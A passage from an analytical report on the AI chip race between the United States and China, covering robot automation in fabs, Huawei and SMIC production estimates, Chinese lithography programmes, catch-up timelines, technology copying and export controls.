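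Robots would probably increase the output of existing fabs only slightly. Patel assumes that EUV machines run 90 percent of the time. If robots eliminated all the downtime, output would rise by at most 11 percent, about as much as compute grows in six weeks at a rate of 2.5-fold a year.

But robots might matter more for building new fabs and making the equipment. The engineer replies that a shortage of workers is easy to fix, because people can learn entry-level technician work in 8 to 10 weeks and become fully qualified in two years. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt instead find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people would limit the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade. But their limit is loose. They consider it unlikely that chip production will allow more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034, and the world's AI compute would perform less than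 10^34 if it grew 2.5-fold a year until then and always ran at its peak 8-bit speed.

In part five of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder groups the work a self-reproducing economy would need according to what a machine would have to do.

| Kind of work | Share |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary after automation, or possible at a computer | More than 50% |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% |
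| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Moving around and handling things | 33% |

Half of the handling work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the robots. Another third is outdoor work such as construction. Installation, maintenance and repair are the hardest to automate, because each job is different and often involves reaching into cramped spaces. Robots have little sense of touch, so they struggle to fasten a connector that they can't see. Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few percent of the work.

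Much of the work of building a fab would be hard for robots. They could help pour the foundations and put up the shell, but would have more trouble connecting hundreds of machines to pipes, cables and gas lines, the kind of work that delayed TSMC in Arizona. Chipmakers could build more of these connections off site in factories, design equipment that robots can reach, and leave the hardest jobs to people. If robots cut the labour needed for construction to a tenth, today's builders could put up ten times as much.

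### Robots at work in late 2026

Chipmakers have started looking for robots to do the remaining manual work. Samsung's chip division has a new robotics team for this purpose, according to the Korean news report *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026). The team will probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*).

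Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly agreeing on a common way to charge mobile robots, so that robots from different manufacturers could share chargers (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, connects this to a wider push for fabs without people.

Boston Dynamics plans to send its four-legged robot Spot to GlobalFoundries' chip plants (The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants*, 2026). Its humanoid, Atlas, will also be tested under real conditions in a chip factory for the first time (The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas*, 2026). Spot will presumably inspect equipment rather than repair it. These projects show that chipmakers see some value in replacing the remaining manual work, but the projects are too new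 to show how much.

More results are available from other industries. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives figures from two robot makers, Aitu and PIABOT. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports how humanoids from the American company Figure performed in unfamiliar homes.

| Robot | Task | Result |
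|---|---|---|
| Aitu | Separating pieces of one type of fabric | 97% success |
| PIABOT G2 | Repetitive work at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error |
| PIABOT G2 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a worker |
| Figure | Tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes | 56% of trials completed |

Robots do best when they repeat one task at one station. Aitu expects its machine to pay for itself in about 18 months, but its general manager says robots still can't run an entire production process without people. A 20-step job with a 97 percent chance of success at each step would succeed only 54 percent of the time. PIABOT's shift without a mistake is more impressive, although a robot that made one mistake in every 760 tasks would have a 5 percent chance of such a run. In car factories, people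 are still faster than humanoids, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Maintaining a fab is more like tidying an unfamiliar home than sorting one type of fabric, and mistakes cost far more. Figure's result does show how much robots can gain from better control, since a version of its model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9 percent of the trials. This supports the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's argument in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that humanoids' brains, more than their bodies, keep them from being very useful yet. If she is right, AGI could make existing robots much more useful soon after it arrives.

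On building sites and in mines, robots have made more progress at driving machines than at other work. Built Robotics runs excavators and pile-drivers without operators, and mining companies increasingly use self-driving trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar. No one yet sells a general-purpose robot that could do the rest of the work on a construction site.

### From thousands of humanoids to millions

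Companies are making thousands of humanoid robots, and Chinese manufacturers make the most. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that Figure and 1X have each opened factories that can make about 10,000 a year. Tesla talks of making a million a year, but he says it has yet to deliver the 10,000 it promised for 2025. Prices are already low, at $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and $20,000 for 1X's NEO, though neither is built for heavy industrial work.

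Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes about ten doublings, or a decade if production doubles every year. But Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots at work about four years after full automation becomes possible, which would require production to double about every five months at first. He compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that companies could make 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

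Robots could not produce such a fast start by building more robots, because there would be too few of them. Manufacturers would have to convert factories that already make cars, motors and electronics, and people would do much of the work. In those first years, a country's existing factories and suppliers could therefore matter as much as the quality of its AI.

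## China's ability to make its own chips, machines and robots

China has more industrial robots and generates more electricity than any other country, but it can't yet mass-produce the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. These gaps largely determine how much computing power it can make for itself.

### Huawei's output depends on memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About half would use LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory common in phones.

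| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | LPDDR, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16 percent of the chips contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will need much more Chinese HBM just to replace the 910C.

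Other estimates are roughly compatible with this one. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, with Huawei taking more than half of the Chinese market. Cambricon, a smaller designer, is aiming for 500,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If Huawei made 1.5 million and Cambricon met its target, only about 100,000 would remain for Alibaba, Baidu and all the other vendors, so probably at least one of the two companies' figures is too high or the total is too low.

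DIGITIMES puts the Chinese vendors' share of the world market at about 13 percent. Their share of computing power is much smaller, because each of their chips is less powerful.

Forecasts made a year earlier look far lower, mainly because they covered fewer kinds of chip. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck and projected that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The rest of Epoch AI's total consists of chips with foreign memory and a chip that Huawei designed to work without HBM.

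CXMT was starting production on about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's model, that rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei could then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

A larger supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does. In 2028, it would have 11 times as much HBM but get nine times as much computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia's total lead in computing power would therefore shrink from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

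Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, fewer than the 23 million Nvidia is selling in 2026.

### Are logic wafers scarce as well?

Some analysts think logic chips are the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*) describe SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. SMIC is the only Chinese contract manufacturer of 7-nanometre-class chips. Its fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it was raising prices (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November, SMIC said the AI chip supply chain would remain tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista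 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

A rough calculation suggests that Huawei should have enough logic wafers. SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At the 45 percent yield assumed earlier for dies of this size, 64 would work, enough for 32 Ascend 950s at two dies each. Making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 33,000 wafers, less than 5 percent of a year's capacity at the 2026 rate. Even at a 15 percent yield, it would take about 14 percent of that capacity.

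But the 950PR doesn't use HBM, so a shortage of HBM can't be what limits its production. Huawei's target of 750,000 of these chips will probably still fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The cause may be very low yields, slow packaging, or phone chips and other designers using most of SMIC's capacity. The capacity estimates are uncertain too. Tom's Hardware estimates about 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more for 2026, but this includes processes as old as 22 nanometres.

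SMIC hopes to expand its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two fabs of its own. In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### How SMIC prints advanced chips without EUV

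The best DUV machines print finer patterns by putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. Even so, they can't print lines much closer together than about 80 nanometres. Chipmakers have two main ways to get past this limit.

One way to print closely spaced lines is to split the pattern between several masks. The first exposure prints every second line, and the next prints the lines in between. Another way is to print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and then remove the line. This leaves two thin walls in place of one line, and repeating the process leaves four. Further exposures cut the lines to the right lengths.

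TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, so the method can work commercially. It becomes much more expensive as the patterns get finer. ASML's fastest immersion machine can process 330 wafers an hour, but only about 82 if a layer needs four exposures. If each extra pass ruined half a percent of the dies, 40 extra passes would leave 82 percent working, before counting other defects.

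JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while similar processes at TSMC take about three months. Exposing the same layer of a chip several times probably explains only part of the difference. Slow production also delays learning, because engineers who had to wait for finished chips before starting the next run could see the results of three runs in two years at SMIC, compared with eight at TSMC.

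SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a TSMC process that fits 224 million into the same area. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser, and doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade.

Huawei hopes to overcome this by stacking layers of logic, an approach it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre. Huawei says that partly folding a phone chip in 2026 raised its density by 54 percent and cut its power use by 41 percent. It plans its first folded Ascend AI chip for 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack denser logic in 2028.

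China has several large, experienced packaging companies, which should help. But stacking AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips. At a defect rate where 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. If Huawei stacked two of the large dies without testing them first, only about 1 percent of the stacks would work. Testing each die before stacking could avoid much of this loss, but Huawei would still have to remove hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 from a phone chip.

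### China's own DUV machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips on DUV machines from ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Suppose an advanced wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, and each machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 90 percent of the time. One machine can then support

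200 × 8,760 × 0.9 / 60 ≈ 26,000 wafers a year

or about 2,200 a month. SMIC would need 27 machines for 60,000 wafers a month, 46 for 100,000 and about 230 for half a million. It might reach the middle figure with ASML machines that are already in China, but it would probably need many new ones to reach the last.

China has begun to make its own immersion lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML ships about 130 a year. The manufacturer is reportedly Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that combined two earlier teams. It is sending the first machines to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. An earlier machine from one of those teams resembled an ASML model from 2008. Aishengna has not published the new machine's speed or accuracy.

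The new machines still need a few important Japanese components, and output in 2026 has been lower because local suppliers fell behind, according to *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* (Tom's Hardware). If Aishengna delivered all 20 machines in 2027 and they worked half as fast as in the calculation above, they could support about 22,000 advanced wafers a month. That would be more than a third of SMIC's projected 2026 capacity, so even mediocre machines would be valuable.

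The AI Futures Project thinks this will take much longer. It forecasts when Chinese DUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips by comparing China's progress with ASML's. One method starts from the date China began and adds the time the global industry took to develop the technology, which gives 2032 to 2038. The other matches the best Chinese prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed from that point, which gives 2033 to 2036.

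Dylan Patel is more optimistic and expects China to make DUV machines entirely from its own parts by 2030. He thinks it could plausibly produce around 100 a year, though he calls this a shot in the dark. The delivery targets for 2026 and 2027 are a little ahead of what ASML's history suggests, but none of the machines has yet been shown to produce 7-nanometre chips reliably. A published yield from SMIC would be much stronger evidence than more delivery targets.

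### The EUV programme

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering and finished it in early 2025, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. The machine generated EUV light but had not made any working chips. Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers on the project.

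The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The optics are a major obstacle, since Chinese suppliers can't yet match the precision of Zeiss's mirrors.

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says 90 percent of the prototype's components are Chinese, but mass production is still three to five years away (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by another method. ASML's production machines have about 600 watts and process about 220 wafers an hour. If everything else were the same, a 15-watt source would allow between five and six wafers an hour and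 a 100-watt source about 37.

The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States to relax its export rules. He points out that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

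Using two methods, the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese EUV machines will enter large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030, but not many. If China then took five to seven years to reach mass production, as ASML did, it would get there between 2035 and 2037.

China could develop EUV lithography machines faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches succeeded. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. China also has strong state funding and, unlike ASML in the 2010s, AI that can write control software and improve simulations.

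On the other hand, ASML worked with suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers. China makes less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings it needs for the more demanding kinds of DUV, and has barely begun research on coatings for EUV. If AI halved the remaining development time from the start of 2028, an EUV machine otherwise due in 2038 would be ready in 2033. China would still have to build hundreds of them to match the number ASML has already sold.

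### Which industrial strengths help make chips

Chinese companies are much better at making other chip equipment. They supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Their share was above 40 percent for etching and for depositing thin films, 25 percent for measurement, and 18 percent for lithography, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. Naura, the largest of them, is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment.

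In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several Chinese chip and equipment companies called their industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They also listed design software, silicon wafers and specialised gases among its bottlenecks, according to the Oman Observer.

The other physical strengths are larger but less closely connected to chips.

| Strength | Recent scale | Help with advanced chips now | Help once robots do the building |
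|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition machines | Over 40% of Chinese fabs' purchases | Large | Large |
| Fab construction | About two years per fab | Moderate, if there are machines to install | Large |
| Electricity | About 540 GW of new capacity in 2025 | Moderate, since it can run inefficient chips | Large |
| Industrial robots | 295,000 installed in 2024 | Small | Large |
| Machine tools | About a third of world production | Small | Large |
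| Steel and cement | About half of world production | Small | Large |

The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. China installed 54 percent of them, more than eight times as many as the United States, and Chinese manufacturers made over half of the robots installed in China. Most industrial robots weld, move or assemble parts in ordinary factories and don't help SMIC print finer patterns on chips. But companies that can make motors, gears and sensors for these robots could also make parts for more general ones.

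New power plants help more directly, because cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more useful, but the number of chips limits how much of that electricity Chinese AI can use. China's electricity consumption rose by 5 percent in 2025, or about 56 gigawatts of continuous demand. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would need 2.25 gigawatts, or 4 percent of that increase. Huawei can therefore link large numbers of inefficient chips, as it does in the CloudMatrix 384, which uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

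This would change if robots could do all the work of construction and manufacturing. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In Damon Binder's model of an industrial explosion, the United States takes about four years to first double its electricity generation, so China would start with roughly what the United States could have after four years. China also has more factories that it could convert to make robots.

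China's manufacturing advantage is smaller if the leader in AI hardware is an alliance rather than a single country. Japan and Germany make many of the best machine tools and industrial robots, and the whole supply chain for EUV machines is outside China. Chinese manufacturers could probably produce ordinary machinery faster than the alliance at first, but they would still have to learn how to make the mirrors, light sources and coatings that limit chip production.

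### AI agents for Chinese chip engineers

Chinese companies can automate chip research too. Empyrean, the country's leading maker of chip design software, had added AI agents to its tools by September 2026. In the RISC-V experiment described earlier, a Chinese model implemented and analyzed a small processor. But an agent can only work as well as the software it controls, and Chinese industry leaders consider the country's chip design software a weakness.

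Limited compute probably won't stop Chinese companies from automating chip design. If one AI engineer needs 10^15 operations a second, which is the estimate for the human brain used in Binder's series, 10,000 of them working continuously would need about 5,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.6 percent of the compute Huawei is making in 2026. Even if they needed 20 times as much, they would use only about 11 percent. Automating AI research would take far more compute, because the agents would also need to train and test new models.

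Weaker models are a bigger problem, especially on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake 61 percent of the time, but at 98 percent per step that falls to 36 percent. In chip design, an agent can often run a test, find the mistake and try again within minutes or hours. In a fab, a bad choice of settings can waste a run that takes months, so a slightly weaker model may be a much bigger disadvantage there.

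SMIC publishes little about its use of AI in fabs, so that use is hard to compare with TSMC's or Samsung's. Because SMIC's yields are low, it has more to gain from AI than TSMC does.

AI could also reduce Huawei's disadvantage in software. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips. In April 2026, it released V4, a model optimised to run on Ascend. AI that writes efficient code for unfamiliar chips could speed up this kind of optimisation, and would make the chips Huawei has already sold more useful.

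### Short timelines, long timelines and the crossing date

In his March interview, Patel largely agreed that fast AI timelines favour the United States and long ones favour China. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, while Chinese AI companies were adding compute much more slowly. If American data centres earn high returns, their owners can keep reinvesting before China has built anything comparable. Patel thinks this could happen even without AGI, because AI revenue is already growing fast.

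If the returns are mediocre, or AI takes longer to become very capable, China will have time to build a complete supply chain. Patel expects China to make great progress over the next five to ten years, and sees no reason it couldn't largely catch up if AI develops slowly enough. He warns that forecasts for 2035 are extremely uncertain.

Whether China can catch up depends on the starting gap and both growth rates. If the leader has R times as much compute, the leader grows l-fold a year and the laggard grows c-fold, they become equal after

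ln R / ln(c / l) years

The table starts from two gaps in 2026. The United States has about 7.2 times as much total compute as China, based on their shares of 72 and 10 percent. Nvidia's annual output is about 26 times Huawei's.

| Leader's growth | Laggard's growth | Total compute crosses | Annual output crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 2037 | 2044 |
| 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 2031 | 2033 |
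| 1.84-fold | 2.5-fold | 2033 | 2037 |

In the last row, the leader slows to the rate calculated earlier for an industry that has run out of wafers to divert from phones and PCs. This makes the crossing dates four to seven years earlier than in the first row, even though the laggard grows more slowly.

China is not on any of these paths now. It had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's output in 2026 would increase that by less than half. The world's total is growing about 2.6-fold a year. Other Chinese designers and foreign chips also add to China's total, but its own production would have to grow much faster for it to overtake anyone.

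The early dates also look physically unrealistic. To reach the 2033 crossing in the last row, China would need about 1.8 billion H100-equivalents. If SMIC reached its goal of half a million advanced wafers a month and used all of them for Ascend 950s, it could make about 97 million H100-equivalents a year at a 45 percent yield. Even a perfect yield would give only about 215 million a year, and China would first need enough memory for them. Denser stacked chips would raise these figures, but Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in its AI chips before 2030.

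A more plausible path to catching up starts from Epoch AI's optimistic case, in which Huawei produces about 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia could make nearly 100 million in 2028. If its output then grew 1.84-fold a year, it would make about 340 million in 2030, 23 times as many as Huawei. If Huawei's output grew 2.5-fold a year after 2030 and Nvidia's kept growing 1.84-fold, Huawei would catch up around 2040.

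The AI Futures Project expects Chinese EUV machines to be in large-scale use at around the same time, and Huawei probably couldn't keep growing so fast without them. On this path, Nvidia would still make about five times as much computing power as Huawei in 2035. If AGI and capable robots arrived that year, the United States would have far more compute, while China would have more electricity and general machinery. China's chances of catching up would then depend on how quickly its AI and robots could learn to make lithography machines.

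## Copying, dependence on allies and export controls

China doesn't have to develop every chip technology itself. It can copy some of the leader's technology, hire people who understand it, or buy or rent finished chips. The United States also can't make advanced chips without its allies. Both facts limit how much of an AI-driven gain in hardware the United States could keep for itself.

### Objections to one country outgrowing the world

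In his August 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced almost all of the world's output. Superexponential growth suggests it could, because the larger economy also grows faster. Davidson considers several objections, three of which apply to chips.

Because countries trade, the relevant comparison is between blocs rather than individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow the US economy. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. He thinks the United States might also reach that share alone, since Britain's share of world output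 rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

No country is self-sufficient, and Davidson's main example is chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to redevelop ASML's expertise before it could expand production. He replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the loss. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. The leader could also cut ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to negotiate better terms.

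This reply seems weaker for chips than for whole economies, because a break would hurt some more than others. Without Korean memory and TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, while China's SMIC could carry on much as before.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing that the model gave better answers when it used more computation to produce them, made similar systems easier to build. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop a rival from getting a few chips or robots and taking them apart.

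He argues that a leader could block much of this copying, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort that would mean forbidding its own companies from making profitable sales. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their current controls on AI chips. He is less sure about copying than about anything else in the paper.

Ordinary business would also spread the new technology. AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States, so American AI companies would sell their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs German workers, who use German factories to build advanced robots. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the work, the German firms may keep most of the profit. Banning these sales would cost the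 AI companies a lot of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

Robots in Germany would still strengthen the American-led alliance against China. Robots in countries that trade with both sides may strengthen it less, because China could buy from the factories there or study the machines inside them.

### Would a lead of a few months be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, disagreed with Davidson in an online discussion of the paper. He argued that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If a rival's engineers need a year to take a product apart and make their own version, the copy is normally a year out of date, but if AI has made the leader ten times as fast, the copy is behind by ten years of progress at the normal rate.

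Kokotajlo also expects secrets to become easier to keep. Once AIs do the research, no human needs to know the important details, so a rival has no one to recruit. The leader's AI would also be better at stopping cyberattacks. He concluded that, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a lead of years in an intelligence explosion, and perhaps with a lead of only months.

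Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too. People copying a technology start with clues, such as the product itself, so he saw no reason for copying to speed up less than invention. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought most technology spreads because companies sell and publish it.

Kokotajlo was comparing superintelligent AI with rival human engineers, while Davidson assumed that both sides had advanced AI. Davidson estimated that in a software explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that copying could be too slow in that case. But he expected the explosion to run out eventually, after which the laggard would get similar AI and might still have years to catch up in industry. Kokotajlo expected the leader to be deep into its industrial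 expansion by then.

Kokotajlo's view therefore depends on a very large software explosion and on robots and factories multiplying within months of it. Davidson's view depends on industry expanding more slowly, or on rivals being able to buy AI nearly as good as the leader's.

They also disagreed about ASML. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the laggard instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company or pay its suppliers to switch sides, and then build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson replied that chip companies already keep their secrets on offline computers and in people's heads, and that ASML's factories contain many years of its suppliers' output.

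For chips, the evidence on build times supports Davidson's argument over Kokotajlo's. ASML needs about four months to assemble a machine, even from parts it already knows how to get, and Zeiss can't quickly make more mirrors for these machines. A new chip takes about a year to go from tape-out to working servers. By the time a rival six months behind had similar AI, the leader would have installed almost none of the chips its better AI had designed. Kokotajlo's argument works much better for software. It works for hardware only if AI first shortens these delays.

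### What a laggard can copy

Engineers can study a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each under an electron microscope. The images show how the designers arranged the memory and arithmetic units, and running test programs shows how fast each part works. Neither method shows how the fab made the chip at a high yield.

| What the laggard obtains | What it can learn | What it still lacks |
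|---|---|---|
| A purchased chip | Architecture, layout, materials | A process fine enough to print it, and a good yield |
| A stolen design | The complete code, and tests for finding bugs | A layout that suits its own fabs |
| An experienced engineer | Which methods work and which failed | The knowledge of colleagues and suppliers |
| A lithography machine | The shape and arrangement of every part | Methods for making the parts, replacements and updates |

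A perfect copy of Nvidia's Rubin would not fit on dies of the same size at SMIC, whose densest process fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Rubin's process does. A stolen design would also need a new layout, because a layout follows the rules of one fab. But the code that describes the chip's logic can be reused, and AI agents already produce layouts for small processors. Better AI could therefore make stolen designs more useful to a laggard.

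SMIC's history shows how far a company can get by hiring engineers and copying processes. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003, accusing it of hiring TSMC staff and taking trade secrets. SMIC paid $175 million to settle in 2005, and agreed to pay another $200 million, plus shares, after losing a second case in 2009. In 2017 it appointed Liang Mong-song, a former senior research director at TSMC, as co-chief executive. By his account, SMIC went from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre technology in about three years. The analysis firm TechInsights examined one of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in 2022 and described the process as a close copy of TSMC's.

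That chip went on sale about three years after TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres. So copying helped SMIC catch up quickly, but it didn't bring SMIC up to TSMC's speed or yield, and TSMC has since moved on to 2 nanometres.

The EUV prototype that former ASML engineers built in China is a similar case at an earlier stage, and at last report it had not produced working chips. Seizing finished machines, for example in a war over Taiwan, might not help much more than copying them, because the machines need regular servicing and parts from ASML's many suppliers. ASML can also reportedly disable them remotely.

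Huawei has also obtained chips from the leader's factories. In 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's Ascend processors. TSMC had sold matching dies to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying it after the discovery. Buying through another company in this way gives a laggard compute without process know-how, but the supply lasts only until someone discovers the arrangement.

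### Allies with a say in the lead

Four partners could each stop most American AI chip production. Taiwan makes the logic dies, South Korea most of the HBM, the Netherlands the EUV machines, and Japan many of the materials and process machines. The United States also has leverage over them. For example, ASML's light sources come from San Diego, and chip designers everywhere depend on American software. The United States also claims the right to control foreign products that rely on American technology, under its foreign direct product rule.

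Forethought expects power to become more widely spread as an intelligence explosion draws on more physical industry.

| Loops driving the explosion | Who controls it | Countries most likely involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
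| All three | Also owners of mines, power plants and construction firms | United States and allies, China, Gulf states and many others |

In Forethought's view, countries such as China and Saudi Arabia do better in the loop with the most robots and factories, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules. This is a problem for the claim that hardware would widen the American lead, because the United States has less control over that loop than over the others.

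China also has some control over materials, because it refines nearly all of the world's new gallium and most of its rare earths. Power chips and the lasers that link data centres use gallium, and the motors of robots and precision machines use rare-earth magnets. China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, banned their export to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. It still uses such controls against individual companies. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* that in June 2026 China prohibited exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American organisations.

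A Chinese embargo on gallium and rare earths could delay parts of the supply chain, but probably not for as long as an embargo on EUV machines delays China. Other countries can build their own refineries with known methods if they accept higher costs, whereas nobody outside ASML has yet made a commercial EUV machine.

### Export rules in December 2026

American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines date from October 2022. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns chips outside China.

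| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips for China | US licence, with H200 applications decided case by case since January |
| AI chips abroad that serve Chinese companies | US licence above a threshold, since November |
| AI chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | US licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers |
| HBM for China | US licence since December 2024 |
| EUV machines for China | The Netherlands has never allowed a sale |
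| Better DUV immersion machines for China | Dutch licence |
| Servicing in China | Americans need a licence to support advanced fabs, while ASML still services its machines |
| Design software for China | US licence for tools to design the newest type of transistor |

The US government has also used chip design software as a bargaining tool. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers to stop selling it to China, and in July it lifted the order as part of a trade deal.

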